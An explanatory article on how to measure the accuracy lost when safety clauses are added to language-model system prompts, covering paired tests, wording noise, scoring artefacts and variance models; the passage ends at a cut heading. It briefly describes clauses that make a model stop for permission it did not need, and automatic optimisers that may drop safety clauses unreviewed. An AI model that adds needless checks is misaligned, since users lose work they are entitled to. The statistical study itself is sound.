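# Prompt-wording noise and the measured cost of safety clauses

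## What is the cost of a safety clause, and how is it measured?

A safety clause is an instruction, usually a sentence or two long, that tells a language model to refuse, check, confirm or avoid something for safety's sake. Developers put such clauses into the text that a model receives before it starts work. A clause can prevent harm, but it can also make the model worse at harmless tasks, for instance by making it stop to ask for permission it did not need. The clause cost is the accuracy lost on those harmless tasks. It can be measured by running the model with and without the clause and comparing the scores. But scores also change for reasons unrelated to safety, and the cost of a single sentence may be too small to distinguish from those other changes.

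### System prompts and the clauses in them

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text. In a chat product, the model receives the user's message after a set of standing instructions written by the company behind the product. These instructions, called the system prompt, set out the model's role, tools and rules.

Providers divide this text up differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, separates system messages, which OpenAI adds, from developer messages, which come from the customer who builds an application. Both outrank the user's messages where they conflict, and users may not know that either exists. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the developer's instructions normally go into a "system" field that precedes every message, according to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system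 messages*. People ordinarily call all of this the system prompt, which Real Python's glossary entry *system prompt* defines as a block of instructions that outranks all user inputs.

Real system prompts can run to thousands of words. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) mixes product information and advice on tone with many safety clauses. One forbids help with malicious code, even for educational reasons. Another covers medicine for children. If the model cannot find the product's label, it should not give a dose from memory and should refer the parent to a pharmacist, a doctor or the chart on the label. These clauses change between models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts of two successive Claude models and found a new paragraph on illegal substances, which permits overdose warnings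 and forbids dosing protocols. An automatic summary he published with the comparison also lists dropped rules, including some meant to keep users from becoming dependent on the model.

Clauses for agents (models that act through software tools) tend to be shorter and more procedural. In *Masked Erosion*, for example, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent that clears stale entries from a simulated computer operations service. One of its safeguards is the four-word instruction "Call ask_owner before deleting."

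### What counts as the cost

Clause cost is the model's accuracy on legitimate tasks without the clause minus its accuracy with the clause. Accuracy is the share of tasks the model gets right. A positive cost means the clause lowers accuracy, and a negative cost means the model did better with the clause.

Restricting the test set to legitimate tasks matters because correct refusals would otherwise count as failures and inflate the clause's measured cost. But the line between legitimate tasks and requests the model should refuse is not always clear. Anthropic's clause on malicious code explicitly applies even when the user has a legitimate purpose, so a security teacher who asks for a sample virus will get a refusal. Whoever assembles the test set has to decide whether to include the teacher's request, and the measured cost depends on that decision.

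The cost also depends on the agent's working conditions. In a study by So and colleagues, the agent could take only a limited number of steps on each ticket. With three steps, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved all of the harmless tickets without safeguards and 30% with a set of four, a joint cost of 70 percentage points. With four steps, the joint cost for that model was zero in calibration runs. Asking the owner uses up a step, which matters a great deal when steps are scarce and hardly at all otherwise. A clause's cost is therefore specific to the model, the tasks and the step limit.

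Clause cost also leaves out the clause's benefit. A developer needs both figures, and the benefit must be measured separately, on harmful tasks. *SafePro* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, compared three models with and without a safety prompt on 100 tasks and found unsafe behaviour 5 to 10% less frequent with the prompt.

### Who uses the number

Developers are the obvious users of these measurements because they decide whether a line stays in the prompt. Some of them test lines one at a time. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 post about its coding tool, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes "ablations", which means removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one does.

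Researchers make the same comparison when they study prompts themselves. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, ran every scenario with and without a safety passage in an otherwise identical system prompt. The passage told the model to "verify that the requested action is authorized and appropriate for your role". The aim was to measure the passage's effect on forbidden actions, but the same design would work equally well for measuring its cost.

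Some programs rewrite prompts automatically. They propose an edit, score the old and new prompts on a batch of tasks, and typically keep the edit if the score goes up. The measured cost of a safety clause then determines whether the clause stays in the prompt, often without review by a developer, who might question a difference of two points.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer tests an office assistant on 200 legitimate tasks. She runs the full set twice, once with a system prompt containing a clause that tells the assistant to confirm before deleting anything, and once with that clause removed. The assistant gets 160 tasks right (80%) without the clause and 156 (78%) with it, so the measured cost of the clause is 2 percentage points.

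Since both prompts faced the same items, she can match the results item by item. This is a paired comparison, and it gives four groups:

| | Right with clause | Wrong with clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without clause** | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| **Wrong without clause** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The clause made no difference to the outcome on 176 of the 200 items. The other 24 are the discordant items, which the assistant got right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Adding the clause changed 14 of them from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, so its cost is (14 − 10) / 200 = 0.02. The overall accuracies, 80% without the clause and 78% with it, reflect the net loss of four items but don't show that 24 outcomes changed.

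**Standard error.** The 200 items are a sample of all the tasks that users might bring, and another sample would have given a somewhat different cost. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For paired data, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computes it from the differences on individual items. Here each lost item counts as +1, each gained item as −1 and every other item as 0, so that the average difference is the cost, 0.02. The calculation then goes as follows:

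- The squared differences add up to 24, one for each discordant item.
- Subtracting 200 × 0.02² = 0.08 corrects for the average and leaves 23.92.
- Dividing by 199 (one less than the number of items) gives the variance of the differences, 0.1202.
- Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.0245.

The paired standard error is therefore about 2.45 points, which is larger than the cost itself.

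The two scores have standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.9 points. If the developer had ignored the pairing and treated the scores as independent, the standard error of their difference would have been √(2.8² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points. The paired figure is smaller because most items are easy under both prompts or hard under both, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, which seems fair, as it requires no additional test items.

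A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the example, that is 2 ± 4.8, or from −2.8 to 6.8 points. If the developer repeated the study many times with fresh items, about 95% of her intervals would contain the true cost. The data are thus compatible with anything from a gain in accuracy of almost 3 points to a loss of almost 7.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no difference. For paired right-or-wrong results, the standard way to compute it is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test sets aside the 176 items on which the prompts agree. If the clause had no effect on accuracy, each item on which they disagree would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) defines the exact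 p-value as the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

With 24 tosses, the probability of a split more even than 14 to 10 (11, 12 or 13 heads) is 0.459. Every other split is at least as uneven as the observed one, so the p-value is 1 − 0.459, or about 0.54. A clause with no effect would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 24 discordant items, a split of 17 to 7 is not significant (p = 0.064), but 18 to 6 is (p = 0.023). The developer could therefore claim a significant loss only if the clause had lowered the score by a net 12 items, or 6 points. The p-value depends on how uneven the split is as well as on the number of items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only 20 items,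 in which one method gets 8 right that the other misses and misses 1 that the other gets right (p = 0.039).

The 0.05 threshold should not carry much weight. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reports a gap of 0.46 points between two models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark with 10,042 items. An approximate version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054, so the same data would be called significant under one version and not the other.

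Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists. If the true cost is 2 points and about 12% of items are discordant, as in the example, the power with 200 items is about 13% by the normal approximation, and lower with the exact test. Studies usually aim for 80%, which would take roughly 2,300 items under these assumptions. The developer's test was very unlikely to detect the cost she was looking for, and she could have calculated this before running it.

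### Two ways to be wrong

The developer could conclude that the clause lowers accuracy by 2 points and delete it. If the clause actually has no effect on accuracy, she has made a Type I error, or false positive. Deleting the clause then removes whatever protection it provided without improving accuracy. Her accuracy figures won't reveal the mistake later, because the clause protected against harmful requests and her test set contains none.

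Or she could read the p-value of 0.54 as proof that the clause is harmless and keep it. If the clause actually lowers the success rate by 5 points, which is well inside her interval, she has made a Type II error, and one legitimate task in twenty now fails because of the clause. Kotawala makes the general point that when a benchmark is too small to resolve a gap between two models, this is not evidence that the models are equal.

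Anthropic seems to have made this second kind of mistake with a line unrelated to safety. It added a limit on answer length to its coding tool's system prompt after several weeks of internal tests found no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt one by one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length limit, and Anthropic withdrew the line. The company's post gives neither an item count nor an interval for the 3%, so an outsider cannot judge how far the drop exceeds what chance could produce, though the complaints suggest a real problem.

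For the invented clause, the study is best read as inconclusive. More items would narrow the interval, but they would not remove another doubt, which would remain even if the split had been 18 to 6 and the p-value 0.023. The standard error in the example accounts for chance in which items went into the test and, because the assistant answered each item once per prompt, chance in individual answers. It does not account for the choice of words. The two prompts differ in safety content, but also in length and in the text that surrounds every other instruction. A significant result would show that changing the prompt changed the score, but not which feature of the change was responsible. Accuracy can move when someone rephrases a prompt without changing its meaning, so rewording this prompt with no safety content might have moved the score as much.

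## How much does accuracy change when only the wording changes?

Wording noise is the variation in accuracy caused by changes to a prompt's phrasing, format or order that don't change its meaning. Published figures range from a fraction of a point to more than 70 points. Much of this range seems to arise because the largest figures measure the gap between the best and worst of many formats, and because some of them are inflated by scoring software that marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. With ordinary rewordings and careful scoring, accuracy on question-answering tests seems to vary with a standard deviation of roughly half a point to two points, which is close to the 2-point loss in the office-assistant example.

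### Format and separators

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy vary by up to 76 points, which is still the best-known figure. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that result as background. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and 76 points was the largest gap, not a typical one.

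Test prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question, and Su and colleagues changed only the separator between those examples. They tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. They ran four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; and CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, the best separator beat the worst by 16 to 29 points, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they ran only on MMLU, scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?", a gap of almost 46 points.

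On ARC-Challenge, the same separators changed the open models' accuracy by only 2 to 10 points, so the noise depends heavily on the test as well as the model. Larger models were not reliably steadier. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy varied by 40 points for the larger Llama and 29 for the smaller one. This may be partly because the models could not tell where one example ended and the next began. Adding a line that named the separator raised the larger Llama's average on CommonsenseQA from 52% to 78%.

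*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of changes on newer models. It covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice tests with 15 kinds of change. Three of these put a run of quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Averaged over the six tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 points with quotation marks and gained 1.5 with spaces. Small open models lost much more. With quotation marks, Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 21.6. The Llama figure appears to be the source of the paper's headline drop of about 21%.

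### Paraphrase and order

Paraphrasing is closer to what a developer does when editing an instruction. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Mistral family and one from the Qwen family, on about 300 questions from each of the two ARC sets (Easy and Challenge). Each model then answered the same questions after the other model had rephrased them. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points for both models on both sets.

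Part of that drop comes from changes in meaning, not just wording. Navarro Carranza inspected the paraphrases and found that some had added or left out information. The samples are also small. If the two scores in each comparison were independent, their difference would have a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points. Pairing should reduce that, but the paper gives no confidence interval.

Romanou and colleagues found much smaller effects with better paraphrases. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question in three ways, and human raters gave about 98% of the rewrites one of the top two marks on a five-point scale. Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and two Llama models did better on the paraphrases than on the originals. The contrast with the earlier drop of 6 to 10 points suggests that a good part of that drop came from the quality of the rewriting,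 although the models and tests also differ.

The healthcare evidence adds little to an estimate of how much wording changes accuracy. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) gave five older general and medical models 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Alkaeed reports in the conclusion that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed, but the results table contains no accuracy figures. The numbers match the table's "response rate", the share of outputs that counted as valid, which fell from 99.2% to 94.2% for GPT-3.5. The experiment therefore seems to have measured how often the models gave a usable response.

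The findings on order are second-hand. Alkaeed cites Guan and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the answer options were reordered. Su and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2022), who found that reordering solved examples could change accuracy a lot, and that the best order for one model often failed for another. They also cite Bertsch and colleagues (2024), who found that models given hundreds of examples were much less sensitive to their order.

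### Range and standard deviation

Most of the figures so far are ranges (the best score minus the worst) or drops from the original wording to the worst alternative. A range measures the extremes, so it grows with the number of wordings a researcher tries. If scores followed a normal distribution, the expected range would be about 2.1 standard deviations for 4 wordings, 3.3 for 12 and 4.1 for 30. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different ranges even if the underlying noise were the same.

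The standard deviation describes how far a typical wording falls from the average wording. For k wordings with accuracies A₁ to Aₖ and mean Ā, it is

s = √[ Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)² / (k − 1) ].

In the padding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.64% on the unchanged prompt, 76.77% with quotation marks, 80.10% with spaces and 79.64% with line breaks. These four scores have a mean of 78.79%, a sample standard deviation of 1.5 points and a range of 3.3 points. The standard deviation is the right figure for an error calculation because a developer who compares two prompts has picked the wordings more or less arbitrarily, without searching for the best and the worst.

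A single outlier can inflate even the standard deviation. Gemma-2-9B scored between 79.0% and 81.4% on CommonsenseQA with 29 of the 30 separators between examples, but 65.0% with the question mark. The range across all 30 is 16.4 points and the standard deviation is 2.9, which falls to 0.4 without the question mark. Few developers would separate examples with question marks, so the smaller standard deviation is probably the better guide to the effect of everyday edits.

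The table shows both measures in percentage points. Su and colleagues report their standard deviations. Those for Romanou and colleagues are calculated from the published accuracies using the formula above, counting the original wording as one of the four variants.

| Change | Model and test | Variants | Range | Standard deviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | GPT-4o, MMLU | 30 | 45.6 | 8.8 | Su and colleagues |
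| Separator | Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 30 | 16.1 | 4.1 | Su and colleagues |
| Separator | Llama-3.1-70B, ARC-Challenge | 30 | 2.6 | 0.6 | Su and colleagues |
| Padding | Llama-3.1-8B, six-test average | 4 | 21.6 | 9.8 | Romanou and colleagues |
| Padding | Claude Opus 4.5, six-test average | 4 | 3.3 | 1.5 | Romanou and colleagues |
| Padding | GPT-5, six-test average | 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | Romanou and colleagues |
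| Paraphrase | Claude Opus 4.5, six-test average | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Romanou and colleagues |
| Paraphrase | Llama-3.1-8B, six-test average | 4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Romanou and colleagues |

The 0.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost certainly too low for a system prompt. It describes an average over six tests, which varies less than a single test does. If the tests varied independently, the figure for one test would be about √6, or 2.4, times as large. The paraphrases also changed each question separately, so their effects largely cancel over thousands of questions. A system prompt is the same for every task, so changing it can push all the results in the same direction. Padding and separators are also the same across questions, which makes them more like an edited system prompt in that respect, although a row of quotation marks is not a normal edit.

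### A flaw in the models or in the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how tests score answers rather than from the models. Many tests use likelihood scoring, which ignores what a model writes and counts the answer option to which it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Other tests search the written response for a fixed pattern, such as a letter after the word "answer". With either method, a model able to answer correctly can be marked wrong because the new prompt has led it to phrase its answer differently.

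To test this, they wrote 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for a response. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were the commercial models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where they could, they scored each test twice, once with the conventional method and once with a model judge, a second language model that uses the question and the reference answer to classify the response as correct or incorrect.

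With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, probably a misprint for 1.7, since twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 cannot lie more than about 2.5 points apart.) Across all seven models, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge under a judge was between 0.4 and 2.0 points. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with an average rank correlation between templates of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under likelihood scoring.

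On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer's results were about as stable as the model judge's. That scorer already simplified expressions and checked whether two formulas were equivalent. Stability seems to depend on whether the scorer accepts a correct answer in any form.

Results from the other studies fit this account. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when its prompt included solved examples and was padded with quotation marks. That is about half what random guessing would score, since most questions had four or five options. The software counted an answer only if the model put it between two specified tags, so a large share of the responses probably failed on format. Su and colleagues found that the standard answer filter did not extract GPT-4o's answers correctly, and replaced it with their own. Their filter may still partly explain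 GPT-4o's 33% score with question marks.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both should have learned the same facts. Under likelihood scoring, the 1-billion-parameter English model scored 5.3 points higher than the Spanish one on ARC-Easy. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

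The same researchers then reworded the answer options. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points in the smallest model and about 14 in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Doing the same to the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Their method, ParaEval, scores every option by the best of up to six phrasings, and it cut the gaps between the matched models to under a point. These shifts in accuracy show that likelihood scores depend strongly on how an option is phrased. They come from picking the most probable phrasing, so they are extremes and do not give a standard deviation.

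Scoring cannot explain all of the variation, though. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. The correctness of individual answers thus changed a good deal while overall accuracy hardly did, as with the 24 discordant items in the office-assistant example.

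Some of the remaining spread would exist even if all templates were equally good. If two templates disagree on 5% of 1,000 items, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, their scores would typically differ by √(0.05/1000), or about 0.7 points. A standard deviation of half a point on a test of that size may therefore reflect little or no lasting advantage for one wording over another.

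Romanou and colleagues make a claim that sounds much stronger, that changes of wording account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They split the variance of correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_items(average correctness of the item) + Average_items(variance across wordings).

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones. This share measures variance in single answers, so it is a poor guide to how far the overall score moves. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right under each of two wordings but misses partly different items, its accuracy is the same, but the differing answers still add to the second term. The researchers ran each wording once, so the term also includes run-to-run noise, and they therefore describe it as an upper bound.

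The artefact argument seems to me to hold up well for the most dramatic figures, especially those from small models under likelihood scoring, but some of the sensitivity is real. In Romanou and colleagues' code-writing test, for instance, models copied the stray spaces in a damaged prompt into their programs, which then would not run, so no judge could fairly have marked those answers correct.

### Judges and their own prompts

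If model judges remove most of the noise, their own sensitivity to wording matters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, each with the original judging prompt and four paraphrases. The 12 datasets covered several kinds of judgment, from yes-or-no questions about a dialogue to scores out of ten for general quality.

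The main measure of agreement between the five wordings was Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a judge received the same prompt five times at a temperature (the setting for randomness) close to zero, kappa was 0.89. When the wording changed, the average across judges and tasks was about 0.40. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Closer paraphrases did not produce more agreement.

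The low average weakens the case for judges less than it first appears, because it comes largely from matters of taste, such as whether a dialogue is interesting. Hua and colleagues used their judge for the narrower task of checking whether a response matches a reference answer. The nearest equivalent in the other study, marking the correctness of an answer against a reference, had an average kappa of 0.47, but individual judges ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Hua and colleagues also found that their judge's verdicts closely matched human majority votes.

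Kappa does not convert into points of accuracy. If a judge gave every answer a 4 under one wording and a 5 under another, kappa would be low, but the difference between two systems would be unchanged. Human annotators rated the paraphrases 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the instructions. Ordinary randomness can also lower kappa as much as rewording does. At a temperature of 0.7, an unchanged prompt produced a kappa of only 0.39.

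The choice of judge does affect accuracy figures, though. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of the 2.0 points seems to come from the judging. For right-or-wrong questions with a reference answer, a model judge or a good parser looks clearly better than likelihood scoring. For open-ended quality, a model judge may remove one wording problem but introduce another.

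### The newest models tested

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, are the newest models in these accuracy measurements, and only Romanou and colleagues tested them. Most of the other evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The figures may not apply to newer models.

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most accuracy when the text was damaged. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 points when each word had a 50% chance of a typo, by 4.6 when common function words were dropped, and by 6.5 when runs of spaces were scattered through the text. Milder additions, such as assigning the model a persona or adding an emotional phrase, lowered accuracy by a point or less.

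GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It scored 74.0% on the original questions and between 73.2% and 74.8% with padding, but never above 70.4% under the other 12 changes. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.2. A gap of about 4 points that appears under so many unrelated changes could reflect a difference between batches of runs. That is a guess, but if it is right, the three paraphrases are best compared with one another. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or 2.6 with the original included.

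Letting a model reason step by step before it answers helped only a little. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the three most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so it may lose less accuracy at higher settings.

Romanou and colleagues changed the test questions but kept the system instruction fixed for the multiple-choice tests. Su and colleagues also report holding the system prompt constant. Both sets of figures are therefore only a rough estimate of the noise from editing a system prompt. The estimate is even rougher for an agent, because one reworded line can affect every step of a long task.

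## When does wording variation confound a clause-cost estimate?

Wording variation confounds a clause-cost estimate when someone tests one wording of a prompt and draws a conclusion about what the clause means. It doesn't when the goal is only to find which of two exact prompts scores higher, because the wording is then part of the comparison. Adding test items doesn't remove the confound. If accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top of the range for ordinary rewordings, the difference between two independently worded prompts has a standard deviation of at least 2.8 points. Using the same base prompt on both sides removes part of that noise, though probably not all of it.

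### Exact text or meaning

A study's estimand is the quantity it sets out to measure. The developer of the office assistant could have either of two estimands in mind. She may want to know whether her current prompt would score higher without the confirmation line, in which case her result applies only to those two versions of the prompt. Or she may want to know how much requiring the assistant to confirm deletions lowers its score, however she words the instruction. In that case, each of her prompts is one sample from the many she could have written.

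*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) prints the exact text of every clause and limits its main findings to those wordings, because word choice, order, length and position may all affect the model. Separate analyses test whether the findings hold for other phrasings.

A developer often needs to answer only the narrow question, because she will ship one exact text. But that answer is a poor basis for deleting a safety clause. If the loss comes from the clause's phrasing, she could reword it and keep the protection, and a comparison of two exact texts does not show whether that would work.

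Test items raise the same issue. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (across all similar questions). Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include extra uncertainty from the choice of test questions.

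Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, takes the broad approach, treating both items and prompt wordings as random samples. The wordings must all measure the same thing, so Messing requires the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method to stay constant across them. Wordings of a safety clause would also have to require the same behaviour. "Confirm before deleting anything" and "Confirm before deleting important files" require different behaviour, so a difference between their costs would not be wording noise.

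### The parts of an observed difference

The observed cost, D, is the sum of four parts:

D = C + T + S + E

- C, the content effect, is the accuracy lost because of what the clause tells the model to do.
- T is the effect of changing the text at all. It includes the luck of a particular phrasing and any effect of making the prompt longer.
- S is item sampling error, which depends on which items went into the test.
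- E is run noise, which depends on how the model happened to answer each item that time.

T is an error for the broad question, which is about C alone, but not for the narrow question, which is about C + T. Averaging over many wordings reduces the random variation from phrasing but not the effect of length, because every version with the clause is longer than the same version without it. Isolating the effect of length requires a control text. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a related control, comparing the effect of an edit with the effect of paraphrases that change a similar share of the prompt.

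Suppose a study writes W wordings of the prompt with the clause and, independently, W wordings without it. It runs each of them R times on the same n items. The random error in D then has the variance

Var(D) = σ_d²/n + 2σ_w²/W + 2σ_x²/(nW) + 2σ_r²/(nWR).

This adapts Messing's formula to the difference between two arms (the two sides of the comparison). The original describes a single score and has further terms for temperature and judge models. This version assumes that both arms are equally noisy, and it has a factor of 2 because each arm contributes its own error.

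| Symbol | What varies | Shrinks with |
|---|---|---|
| σ_d² | The clause's cost from one item to another, averaged over wordings and runs | n |
| σ_w² | Overall accuracy from one wording to another, within an arm | W |
| σ_x² | How well a particular wording suits a particular item | n and W |
| σ_r² | The result from one run to another, for the same prompt and item | n, W and R |

A larger test set therefore shrinks every term except the one for wording, and more runs shrink only the one for run noise.

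The office-assistant study used one wording per arm and one run. Its standard error of 2.45 points includes σ_d, σ_x and σ_r but not σ_w.

### The 2.8-point floor

With a wording standard deviation of 2 points in each arm and one independent wording per arm, the wording term is 2 × 2² = 8. Its square root is 2.8 points, and it does not depend on n. The table adds this term to the error in the office-assistant example for increasingly large test sets. The last column gives the probability that the developer finds a significant difference when the clause's content has no effect on the score, if she uses the standard error from her items.

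| Items | Standard error from items | Standard deviation with wording noise | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.45 | 3.7 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 60% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 87% |

More data thus makes the wrong conclusion more likely, because the two texts really do score differently.

Messing found the same pattern in a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model responses is better. The simulation replaced the voters with a model judge and computed 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time. Both the choice of judge and the wording contributed to this shortfall, so it overstates the effect of wording alone.

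The floor is proportional to the wording noise, and 2 points is a fairly pessimistic assumption. If the noise were half a point, the floor would be 0.7 points. Messing's results on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, are near that lower end. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points and a floor of about 1 point. The prompt-related terms together made up 2.7% of the variance in a design with 200 questions and four wordings.

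But Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. With that wording, the software cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share from 2.7% to 70%. This supports the earlier finding that scoring problems account for much of the largest wording noise. A clause-cost study should therefore check for cut-off or unreadable answers before it treats a difference between wordings as real.

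### Sharing the base prompt

The 2.8-point figure applies when the two prompts are worded independently, as when a developer compares an old prompt with a rewritten one that also contains a new clause. Most clause tests avoid much of this noise by using one base prompt with and without the clause. If a phrase elsewhere in the base happens to lower the score, it lowers both scores, so its effect largely drops out of the difference. A study can repeat this test with several paraphrases of the base.

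How much cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the two arms' accuracies across base wordings. If both arms have the same wording standard deviation, the wording term becomes

σ_g²/W, where σ_g² = 2σ_w²(1 − ρ).

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the clause's cost across base wordings. With σ_w at 2 points and one base prompt, the floor is 2.8 points if ρ is 0, 2.0 if it is 0.5 and 0.9 if it is 0.9. The floor is zero only if ρ is exactly 1, which would mean that the clause's cost is the same under every base wording.

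There is no strong reason to expect a clause's cost to be the same under every base wording. A model told to "finish every task" may stop to ask more or less readily than one told to "help with every task", even with the same clause added. This dependence is the interaction between clause and base wording. The office-assistant study uses the same base in all its arms, so its wording noise is σ_g and is probably well below 2.8 points. But with only one base, the study gives a single estimate of the cost and can't show how much the cost varies between bases.

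*AfriSyCo* (2026) found a large interaction of this kind. It measured how often models chose a target answer, and how much that rate rose when the prompt asserted the answer confidently. An instruction to "verify independently" made models choose the target less often on average, but raised the extra effect of assertive wording from 20.5 to 40.2 points. The instruction's effect therefore differed by almost 20 points between assertive and non-assertive prompts. Paraphrases of a base prompt should produce a much smaller interaction, because the outcome here was not task accuracy and a confident assertion is a cue with its own meaning.

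Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is closer to the problem of clause cost. It covers 17 models under six harnesses (the software around a model, including its system prompt and tools). Comparing two models under the same harness is much like comparing two arms with the same base prompt, since anything that helps both equally cancels. The interaction between model and harness does not cancel, and it had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs, separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. None remained separate once Messing added the interaction and the uncertainty about tasks. Harnesses differ in much more than wording, so 3.5 points is too high for a paraphrased system prompt, but the result shows that sharing a setup does not guarantee that its effects cancel.

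Sharing the base prompt also does not account for variation in the clause's own wording. If a study adds one confirmation line to ten base prompts, its average cost applies to that line in many contexts. To generalize to confirmation clauses, the study would also need several versions of the line. Differences between versions add another variance term, which shrinks as the number of versions grows.

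Researchers who fit a statistical model to such data have to allow for the interaction explicitly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats the systems under comparison as a fixed effect and the questions as random effects, and shows that with two systems this gives the same result as the paired standard error in the worked example. Extending the model to clauses means adding base wordings as a second random effect. In the notation of the statistics package lme4, it would be

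`score ~ clause + (1 + clause | item) + (1 + clause | base)`.

The "1" in each bracket lets some items and bases be harder than others, and "clause" lets the cost vary between them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding this second part, called a random slope, when the same items appear in both conditions. Leaving out the random slope for bases sets σ_g to zero, which makes the interval too narrow if σ_g is actually larger. Omitting other terms can also change the results. In Mandujano Reyes's analysis of six models, adding a question-level term that was initially left out reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 points to 1.30.

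### Run noise

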